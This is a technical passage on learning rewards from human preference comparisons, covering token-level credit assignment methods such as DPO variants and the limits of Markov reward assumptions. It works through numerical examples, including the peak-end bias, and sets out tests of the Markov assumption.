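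Assuming that the reward is a sum over features of the text restricts the reward only if the features omit some information in the text. For example, if the reward is a fixed amount per factual error plus a fixed amount per word, comparisons of sufficiently varied answers determine both amounts.

Dong and colleagues also study how such simplification affects a reward model's prediction error when many people label the data. They split the avoidable error into two parts. One comes from features that treat different answers as the same, and the other from pooled preferences that no single reward can fit. Suppose labellers on average prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.1, but differences in any reward must add up to zero. Features that don't distinguish answers 1 and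 3 hide the cycle but force the model to predict a tie between them. In experiments on synthetic data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, richer features reduced the first part of the error and increased the second. The total was often lowest for features of intermediate richness.

These experiments measure how well a reward function predicts choices between whole items. They don't test whether it assigns reward to the right tokens. A single Boltzmann labeller produces no cycles, so features rich enough to distinguish all answers would fit that labeller perfectly. The reason to use simpler features would then be to reduce the number of reward functions that fit.

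Developers can also collect labels on single steps, a method called process supervision. These labels, like comparisons of short segments, can reveal rewards that comparisons of complete trajectories leave undetermined, provided the labeller judges the step itself and not how promising the solution looks after it. Because the state is the whole text, each label applies only to a step in that exact text, and the network has to generalise to steps in other texts.

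*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) instead adds information that the total score doesn't contain, taken from automatic checkers. For each checker, the method runs a model over the finished answer twice, with and without the checker's information, such as a reference answer. Tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the runs receive most of the credit or blame. In one example, a database query refers to a nonexistent table called "telefone", and the penalty falls mainly on that word and the selected columns. The designer still has to choose the rule for turning changed predictions into credit.

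### Experiments on token credit

Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The DPO scores identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. This suggests that a network can generalise from preferences between whole answers to useful scores for parts of an answer. However, the evidence is a visual inspection of a few examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

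*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a school maths problem on which DPO gave high scores to line breaks in both the preferred and the rejected answer, but not to important numbers. The paper's method, Q-RM, trains a separate network to score tokens, so the scores don't depend on how likely a language model is to write each token. It gave high scores to correct numbers and low scores to wrong ones. Both methods learn from preferences between whole answers, so the difference in token scores comes from how they represent and fit the reward.

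Q-RM also changes the preference model by averaging token rewards instead of adding them, so the potential at the prompt cancels only between answers of equal length. Chen and colleagues replace the remainder, along with some other terms, with one constant for all pairs.

Most of the results reported for Q-RM concern the language models trained with it. Compared with a reward model that scores only whole answers, Q-RM raised the share of maths problems solved at the first attempt by 5.85 percentage points with one reinforcement learning algorithm and 4.70 with another. On one set of problems, training converged 12 times as fast. The whole-answer reward model could predict preferences more accurately than Q-RM and still train a worse policy, so accuracy on held-out preferences is a poor guide to how useful the token scores are.

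*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise illustrates token credit with one pair of answers. In that example, a variant of DPO gives more reward to important phrases such as "descending order". The paper's measurements are for whole answers, where the average gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers was 0.74 for the variant and 0.54 for DPO.

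In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method that runs an existing reward model on every partial answer and gives each token the change in score it causes. These changes add up to the score of the complete answer minus the score of the bare prompt, so this is potential shaping of a reward given at the end. They describe the token rewards as non-Markov because each depends on two successive texts, but the longer text contains the shorter one, so the rewards are Markov in the token process. The reward model was trained only on complete answers, so its scores for partial ones are extrapolations that have not been checked against any preferences.

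On a question-answering dataset, dividing the reward among tokens in this way raised the share of one model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to its answers before reinforcement learning, from 33.5 to 59.5 per cent. On summaries written by a newer model it made little difference (79.0 against 78.5 per cent). Li and colleagues then added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the rewards' own spread within an answer, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total fixed. Training still worked better than with the whole reward at the end, so it can give good results even when token credit is badly distorted. But the choice of division can still affect learning, since a rival method that divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights did worse on the question-answering task than no division.

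*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the token scores of one DPO model to weight each token when training a second. Zhu and colleagues tried this with scores from two DPO models with different values of λ. An AI judge preferred these models' answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 34.8 and 41.7 per cent of the time. The corresponding second-stage models reached 42.8 and 43.9 per cent, and both scored 34.3 on another benchmark. They count this robustness as a strength, but it also means that the benchmark results are little help in determining which set of token scores is closer to the truth.

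Token credit can change during a single training run. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) recomputes token weights as training proceeds. Only 33.6 per cent of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were also in the final top fifth, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The fit to the preferences also changes during training, so not all of this movement is between equivalent rewards. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that shaping makes token rewards non-unique and adopt the DPO log-ratio as a convention. For one model, their method raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 40.8 to 50.6 per cent, while fixed weights gave 41.2 per cent. On a different benchmark, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9 with their method.

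These experiments measure downstream performance or the fit to whole answers. A test of identification would need a labeller whose reward for each token is known, such as a computer program. Suppose one program rewards a correct number as soon as it appears, and another gives the same total at the end of the answer. The two programs would choose between any pair of answers with the same probabilities, so a method that learns only from those choices could not return the right token rewards for both. If it recovered the first program's rewards, that would be because of its own assumptions about where reward belongs.

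## When the assumed structure is wrong

If the agent in the example with A, B and M earns 8 for taking exit y after coming through B, but still earns 0 for taking it after coming through A, the return of BY rises from 0 to 8. The returns of AX, AY and BX stay at 5, 3 and 2.

If the labeller compares only AX, AY and BX, the choices are the same as before. A Markov reward with an exit gap of 2 and a route gap of 3 fits them perfectly and implies that BY is worth 0. An agent trained on this reward takes AX and loses 3. More labels for the same three trajectories would not help. Checking the rank of the data would not reveal the problem either, because these trajectories fully cover a Markov reward.

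All the Markov rewards that fit these comparisons differ only by potential shaping, and under all of them BY scores 5 less than AX. Potential shaping describes the ambiguity among these rewards but does not measure how far the whole family is from the truth. Skalse and Abate treat these two problems separately in their work on learning from behaviour. They cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models led to smaller ones.

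Fitting a history-dependent reward to the same three trajectories would leave the return of BY undetermined, which is less useful than a prediction but not wrong.

Small departures from the Markov assumption can also cause large errors when a model extrapolates. Suppose the true returns differ from those of some Markov reward by at most $\varepsilon$ on every trajectory. The agent makes $n$ successive choices, and the labeller compares one reference trajectory with $n$ others, each changing a different choice. The Markov prediction for the trajectory that changes all $n$ choices is the sum of the $n$ other returns minus $n - 1$ times the reference return. Its error can be as large as $2n\varepsilon$, which is $40\varepsilon$ for 20 choices. In the example, $n$ is 2 and the closest Markov reward is off by 2 on every trajectory, so the prediction for BY is off by 8.

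If the labeller reports all four returns, no Markov reward fits them. The least-squares fit is a compromise:

| Trajectory | True return | Markov fit |
|---|---|---|
| AX | 5 | 3 |
| AY | 3 | 5 |
| BX | 2 | 4 |
| BY | 8 | 6 |

The fit now correctly ranks BY first, but it puts exit y above exit x by 2 on both routes. If the way to B is blocked, the agent goes through A, leaves by y and earns 3 instead of 5. Boltzmann comparisons lead to the same ranking. With β = 1 and all six pairs compared equally often, the most likely Markov reward puts y above x by about 0.86 and B above A by about 0.29. It predicts that the labeller prefers AX to AY 30 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 88 per cent.

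When the true reward is Markov and coverage is complete, the frequency of each trajectory in the data affects only how quickly the estimates settle. Here it changes the answer even with unlimited data. The next table gives the result of a weighted least-squares fit in which AX, AY and BX are equally common and BY is rarer:

| Frequency of BY relative to each of the others | Trajectory the agent chooses | Loss |
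|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | AX | 3 |
| Between 1/5 and 3/7 | AY | 5 |
| Above 3/7 | BY | 0 |

A little data on BY is therefore worse than none, because it is enough to make the model favor exit y but not enough to make it favor going through B to get there.

### Preferences that no Markov reward can express

The labeller in the changed example ranks BY first, then AX, AY and BX. Under a Markov reward, preferring AX to AY requires exit x to be better than exit y, and preferring BY to BX requires the opposite. The order therefore rules out every Markov reward, whatever the sizes of the gaps.

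*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues) gives an example of the same form. An agent acts once in each of two states, choosing from the same two actions each time. The good trajectories are the two in which it takes different actions, and the bad ones are the two in which it takes the same action twice. Each state-action pair occurs once among the good trajectories and once among the bad ones, at the same step. Under any Markov reward, the two good returns therefore have the same sum as the two bad returns, so the good trajectories can't both have higher returns than the bad ones. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not change this.

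Another example from the same paper is a robot on a grid that should keep moving in one direction, no matter which. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that detects the problem. For each preferred trajectory $\zeta_1$ and rejected trajectory $\zeta_2$, it writes down the inequality

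$$(c(\zeta_1) - c(\zeta_2)) \cdot R \geq \varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is the vector of discounted transition counts from the section on coverage. A linear program then looks for the reward $R$ that makes ε as large as possible, with some limit on the size of the rewards. If the best ε is positive, $R$ reproduces the ranking. Otherwise no Markov reward does. In the example, two of the inequalities say that the exit gap is at least ε and at most −ε, so ε can't be positive.

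The linear program's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that rewards may be any real numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that a version with only finitely many possible reward values is NP-hard, so it probably has no fast algorithm. The linear program also depends on an error-free ranking. If the labeller ranks one pair incorrectly, the program may find no Markov reward even though one exists.

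To see how common such preferences are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They then checked whether a Markov reward could single out each set. In nearly every environment, no Markov reward could single out some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike.

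For short trajectories, we can count how many rankings a Markov reward can produce. If an agent makes two successive choices between two actions and passes through the same states whatever it chooses, its four trajectories have 24 possible rankings without ties, and a Markov reward can produce eight of them. With three choices, there are eight trajectories and 40,320 rankings, of which a Markov reward can produce 96, or one in 420. These counts measure how much the Markov assumption excludes, but not how often it fails in practice, because people's preferences are not random rankings.

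Bowling and colleagues address the question with five axioms. The first four are the usual ones for expected utility: the labeller can compare any two lotteries, has no cyclical preferences, keeps the same preference when both options are mixed with the same third one, and is indifferent between a middle-ranked option and some mix of a better and a worse one. The fifth is the condition from the section on finite memory about placing a step in front of two histories. Without discounting, a labeller who satisfies it doesn't care which of two histories gets an extra first step if a coin flip decides which history happens.

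In the example, this becomes a choice between two equal-probability gambles, one over AX and BY and the other over AY and BX. A labeller with a Markov reward is indifferent between them. With the original returns, both gambles are worth 2.5, but with BY at 8, the first is worth 6.5 and the second is still worth 2.5. Bowling and colleagues attribute Abel and colleagues' example to a violation of this fifth axiom. Their step-dependent discounting can't repair it, because exit x is better after A and worse after B, so one of the discount factors would have to be negative.

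Some preferences violate the earlier axioms, and even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot represent them. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals with a constraint on an average. Suppose a courier company wants the fastest deliveries possible as long as no more than 1 per cent of parcels break on average. Whether a fast but rough delivery is acceptable then depends on how careful the other deliveries are, so no assignment of returns to single deliveries can express the company's preference.

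### Fitting both kinds of model to the same labels

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes five tasks designed to violate the Markov assumption. In four of them, an agent moves around a flat area for up to 100 steps, and the state contains only its position. In the Key task, a treasure zone gives reward only if the agent has already visited another zone to collect a key. In the other three, the treasure changes from harmful to valuable after 50 steps, moves back and forth, or gives more reward the longer the agent has spent charging. In the fifth task, a lunar lander must spend 50 steps on its pad, then take off again and hover. A computer program labelled each trajectory with its exact return, so these experiments involve neither people nor comparisons.

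In the Key task, a Markov network predicted returns with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.36 for the best recurrent network. But the recurrent network's error on the rewards of single steps was 0.010, hardly better than the Markov network's 0.011. It was trained to predict only the total, and Early and colleagues calculated step rewards afterwards from the changes in its prediction. Another recurrent network, which produced a reward at every step, predicted returns about as well (0.39) but had a reward error of only 0.001. Allowing for history made it possible to fit the returns, but how the return was divided among the steps depended on the network's design, as one would expect from the freedom that history potentials leave.

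Early and colleagues also swapped some of the labels at random. On almost every measure in the four navigation tasks, their best design did as badly as the Markov network with clean labels only after they swapped at least 30 per cent of them. Both the reward model and the agents needed the memory. Agents that saw only the ordinary state performed poorly even with the true rewards.

In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues themselves compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips for each of 12 tasks. They fitted a Markov network, a recurrent network and a transformer to the same comparisons, then trained agents on each learned reward. The table gives average scores, where 100 is expert performance or, for the robot arm, success on every attempt.

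| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Markov | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze (4) | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping (4) | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm (4) | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The last column is weaker evidence that people's preferences depend on history than it first appears. The recurrent network could also use history, but it beat the Markov network in only six of the 12 tasks. The transformer beat the Markov network in ten, but it also models choice differently, weighting each step's reward by an amount that depends on the whole clip. The transformer did well even when a program generated the labels from the benchmark's Markov reward. Kim and colleagues suggest that it produces a reward that is easier to learn from. Agents trained on the benchmark's reward had the highest average in all three groups, so there is a Markov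 reward that leads to good behaviour in these tasks.

The double backflip is a clearer case. Kim and colleagues taught it to a one-legged robot with 300 comparisons. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has turned over, which the robot's current pose does not show. An agent trained with a Markov reward failed to learn the trick.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *PrefMoE*, with labels from up to 100 annotators per task. On six walking, running and hopping tasks, agents trained with a Markov reward scored 60.7 on average, against 77.4 with PrefMMT, an existing transformer model. On five robot-arm tasks, the success rates were 62.7 and 73.4 per cent. The largest gap, 27.5 against 78.6, was on recordings of a hopping robot at very different levels of skill. Yuan and colleagues explain that a burst of speed can look good at the time and still lead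 to a fall. In a task where the arm closes a window, the Markov model had the best score, 75.4 against 74.4. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a routine sequence of movements on which the annotators almost always agreed.

The flexible model was also more sensitive to wrong labels. When Yuan and colleagues flipped a further 30 per cent of the labels on the walking, running and hopping tasks, PrefMMT's average fell to 57.0, while a Markov model that filters out suspicious labels scored 59.8. The best model in the study, which combines several transformer-based rewards to represent annotators with different tastes, scored 84.3 on these tasks with the original labels. Part of what a single reward misses may therefore be disagreement between people rather than the influence of history.

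Both studies report their widest relative gaps in the ant mazes. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) left these mazes out of its tests because of a critical bug that An and colleagues reported in 2023, so the ant-maze scores deserve less weight.

Rajaram and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the benchmark's at each step. On one set of hopping data, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.09 with the benchmark's. Agents trained on them still scored 89.6 on average, compared with 80.8 for agents trained on the benchmark's rewards. Scores varied widely between runs, but the example shows that a good policy can come from step rewards that are almost uncorrelated with the intended ones. The policy scores in these studies are evidence about which models train good agents, and only indirectly about whether the labeller's reward is Markov.

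### When the model of choice is wrong

A labeller may assign Markov rewards to steps but judge trajectories by a rule other than summing those rewards. Kim and colleagues mention a model by Knox and colleagues (2022) in which people prefer the clip with less regret, where regret is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When transitions are deterministic, this model describes the labeller from the section on segments, who also considers how promising the situation looks at the end of a clip.

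For complete trajectories from one start, regret is a constant minus the return, so a labeller makes the same choices whether comparing regret or return. For short clips, the choices differ. If the labeller is comparing regret between short clips, a developer who assumes that the labeller adds up rewards will recover a shaped version of the true reward. That version is still Markov, so allowing the model more memory would not correct it. Kim and colleagues found that their own labels often disagreed with those of a program that added up the benchmark's rewards. In the maze, for example, a person considers which way the ant is heading, but the program doesn't. The person's labels could reflect a judgement about the ant's prospects as easily as a preference about its past.

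The reverse also happens: a rule for judging trajectories can make a Markov reward look history-dependent. Psychologists have found that people often remember an experience by its best or worst moment and its end, which they call the peak-end rule. Take the original example, where BY is worth 0, and a labeller who scores each trajectory by the average of its highest reward and its last reward:

| Trajectory | Rewards in order | Sum | Peak-end score |
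|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 2, 1, 2 | 5 | 2 |
| AY | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| BX | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| BY | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exit x now seems better than y by 1 after A and by 2 after B. A reward with one bit of memory reproduces these scores exactly, and an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer Ax to Bx. If the person really cares about the sum, this agent may lose 3 by choosing Bx. The least-squares Markov fit predicts the scores less well, but it puts A above B by 0.5 and x above y by 1.5, so an agent trained on it chooses Ax. Here the false Markov assumption happens to average out some of the labeller's bias.

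Comparisons alone can't determine whether an effect of history reflects what the labeller values or a flaw in how they judge. The hidden memory in Early and colleagues' model may represent a wish to have things done in a certain order, a change of mood, or a bias such as the peak-end rule. Skalse and Abate cite related impossibility results by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) for learning a person's reward and decision rule together from one stream of data. If the learning method favours simple explanations overall, some wrong combinations of reward and decision rule will always look as good as the right one.

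Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF*, study labellers whose feedback depends on internal states that the learner can't fully observe. Their framework includes reward machines as a special case. For numerical feedback, they give algorithms with better guarantees than treating the whole history as the state would provide. They also show that comparisons need separate treatment, because the obvious way to reuse an algorithm designed for numerical feedback can keep incurring losses indefinitely.

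The remedy depends on what determines the internal state. If a labeller becomes annoyed when a robot breaks a plate and judges the rest of the clip more harshly, the annoyance works like a memory value, and a finite-memory reward can represent it. If the annoyance lasts into the next comparison, that comparison's label depends on something outside both of its clips. Adding memory within the trajectory would not help, but showing the pairs in random order would at least prevent the mood from favouring particular trajectories.

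### Testing the Markov assumption

For the example, a Markov reward requires

$$G(\text{AX}) - G(\text{AY}) = G(\text{BX}) - G(\text{BY}).$$

This is the condition for letting two histories share a memory value, applied to the two ways of reaching M. To test it, the labeller compares AX with AY and BX with BY. With BY at 8, the labeller prefers exit x 88 per cent of the time after A and about once in 400 times after B, so ten comparisons of each pair would nearly always be enough to reveal the difference. If the exit gap is 2 after A and 1 after B, the labeller picks x 88 and 73 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting this smaller difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires a little over a hundred comparisons of each pair.

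The test doesn't depend on the Boltzmann formula. A Markov reward makes the two probabilities equal whenever the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in return. They are also equal for a crowd if the same mix of people labels both pairs. Suppose half the labellers value exit x at 4 more than exit y and the other half value them equally. The crowd chooses x 74 per cent of the time after both A and B. A peak-end labeller also fails the test, so a failure shows that history affects the judgement but not why. For a labeller who never errs, the choice between the two gambles can be used instead.

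Testing whether a reward is Markov takes more trajectories than identifying it under that assumption. In the example, three trajectories determine a Markov reward as fully as comparisons can, but they can't test the assumption because any labeller's contrasts between them would fit some Markov reward. With ten successive choices between two actions, 11 well-chosen trajectories are enough for identification, and comparing all 1,024 would add 1,013 conditions to check. To find out in advance whether a set of comparisons could reveal a particular kind of memory, one can compute the rank of the difference vectors over ordinary transitions and over product transitions. If the two ranks are equal, any contrasts the model with memory can produce would also fit some Markov reward.

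The test also requires different histories that reach the same state and can continue in the same way. In a simulator, a developer can often arrange this by bringing the agent to the same place along two routes and replaying the same actions. In the Key task, for instance, the labeller could compare entering the treasure zone with staying away, once when the agent has the key and once when it doesn't. Outside simulators, a robot rarely returns to exactly the same position and speed, so a difference between the two comparisons may come from a small difference in state rather than in history. For a language model whose state is the whole text, different histories never share a state, so the test is impossible unless the developer first declares some texts equivalent.

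Murjani and Patel give a practical example of data that can't settle such a question. A freight planner believes that delays persist, and so avoids a shipping lane for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner's records contain many late deliveries and many shipments on the lane, but no shipment straight after a late one, so they can't show whether the belief is true. Sending one shipment straight after a delay would begin to test it.

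Their algorithm finds such gaps for any two candidate models with finite memory. It runs both automata side by side and visits every pair of nodes that the recorded policy can reach, looking for an action on which the two models predict different observations. If it finds none, no amount of data from that policy can separate the models. Searching over other actions as well then shows which experiment would separate them. The algorithm agreed with exhaustive checking on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried, and it took under five seconds on a case with about a million pairs of nodes. The algorithm relies on an observation at every step. With comparisons of whole trajectories, it would have to look for a pair of continuations on which the two models predict different contrasts.

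### Held-out comparisons and the choice of memory

A more routine check is to keep some comparisons out of the training data and see how well the fitted reward predicts them. But if the data contain only AX, AY and BX, the held-out comparisons involve the same three trajectories. A Markov reward and a history-dependent one then both predict 85 per cent of the labels, the most possible given the labeller's errors. If the held-out comparisons include all six pairs and the Markov model was fitted to the same mix, it predicts 64 per cent and the history-dependent model 92 per cent. A developer should therefore hold out whole combinations of history and continuation, such as every trajectory that goes through B and leaves by y. A Markov reward has to predict these from the other combinations, which it can do only by relying on the Markov assumption.

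An accuracy of 64 per cent on held-out labels is hard to judge by itself, because the labeller may be inconsistent. Asking for the same comparison several times gives an estimate of that inconsistency. The accuracy can also be compared with that of a model with more memory, fitted to the same labels. If that model predicts the held-out labels no better, either the additional memory doesn't matter or there is too little data to learn its effect.

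The right amount of memory therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the labeller. Take the earlier agent with 20 choices, random data and a nearly indifferent labeller. With $C$ contrasts to estimate from $N$ comparisons, the variance of the estimated advantage of the target policy is $2C/N$. A Markov reward has 20 contrasts and a window of two choices has 39. If effects between neighbouring choices add $b$ to the true advantage, the Markov model misses them, and the mean squared errors are

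$$b^2 + \frac{40}{N} \quad \text{(Markov)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{78}{N} \quad \text{(window of two)}.$$

The longer window is better once $N$ exceeds $38/b^2$, which is 152 comparisons for $b = 0.5$ and 3,800 for $b = 0.1$. A model of the full history would also capture the missing effects, but for $b = 0.5$ it would need more than eight million comparisons to do better than the Markov model.

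This suggests starting with a short window and lengthening it for as long as the held-out predictions improve. The procedure can stop too early. In the Key task, the agent may have picked up the key 50 steps before it reaches the treasure. Windows of two, three or ten steps would barely improve the predictions, and the developer might conclude that history doesn't matter. A bit that records whether the agent has the key would do better than any of these windows, but a person has to think of it or a recurrent network has to learn it from the labels.

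A common reply to all these problems is to restore the Markov property by enlarging the state. Under the first four axioms, this always works if the state includes the whole history, but Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent may be unable to compute the resulting reward. Abel and colleagues give the rapid growth in the number of histories as one reason to doubt that such rewards are reasonable to learn. With 20 choices, this growth raised the earlier estimate from 4,000 comparisons to about 210 million.

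Enlarging the state also prevents us from inferring BY from AX, AY and BX, and that inference made the assumption attractive. Calling a reward Markov is an empirical claim only if we also specify the state, because that determines which histories the model treats alike.

A developer who prefers to keep the small state can instead work out how large its error would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the labeller has compared AX, AY and BX, and the exit gap after B may differ from the gap after A by at most $d$. The return of BY then lies between $-d$ and $d$, so BY can be better than AX only if $d$ is above 5. If a difference of that size seems possible, the easiest remedy is to have the labeller compare AX with BY. The Markov fit predicts that the labeller will choose BY less than once in 100 times. If BY is really worth 8, the labeller will choose it about 95 times in 100, so a few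 labels will reveal the error.
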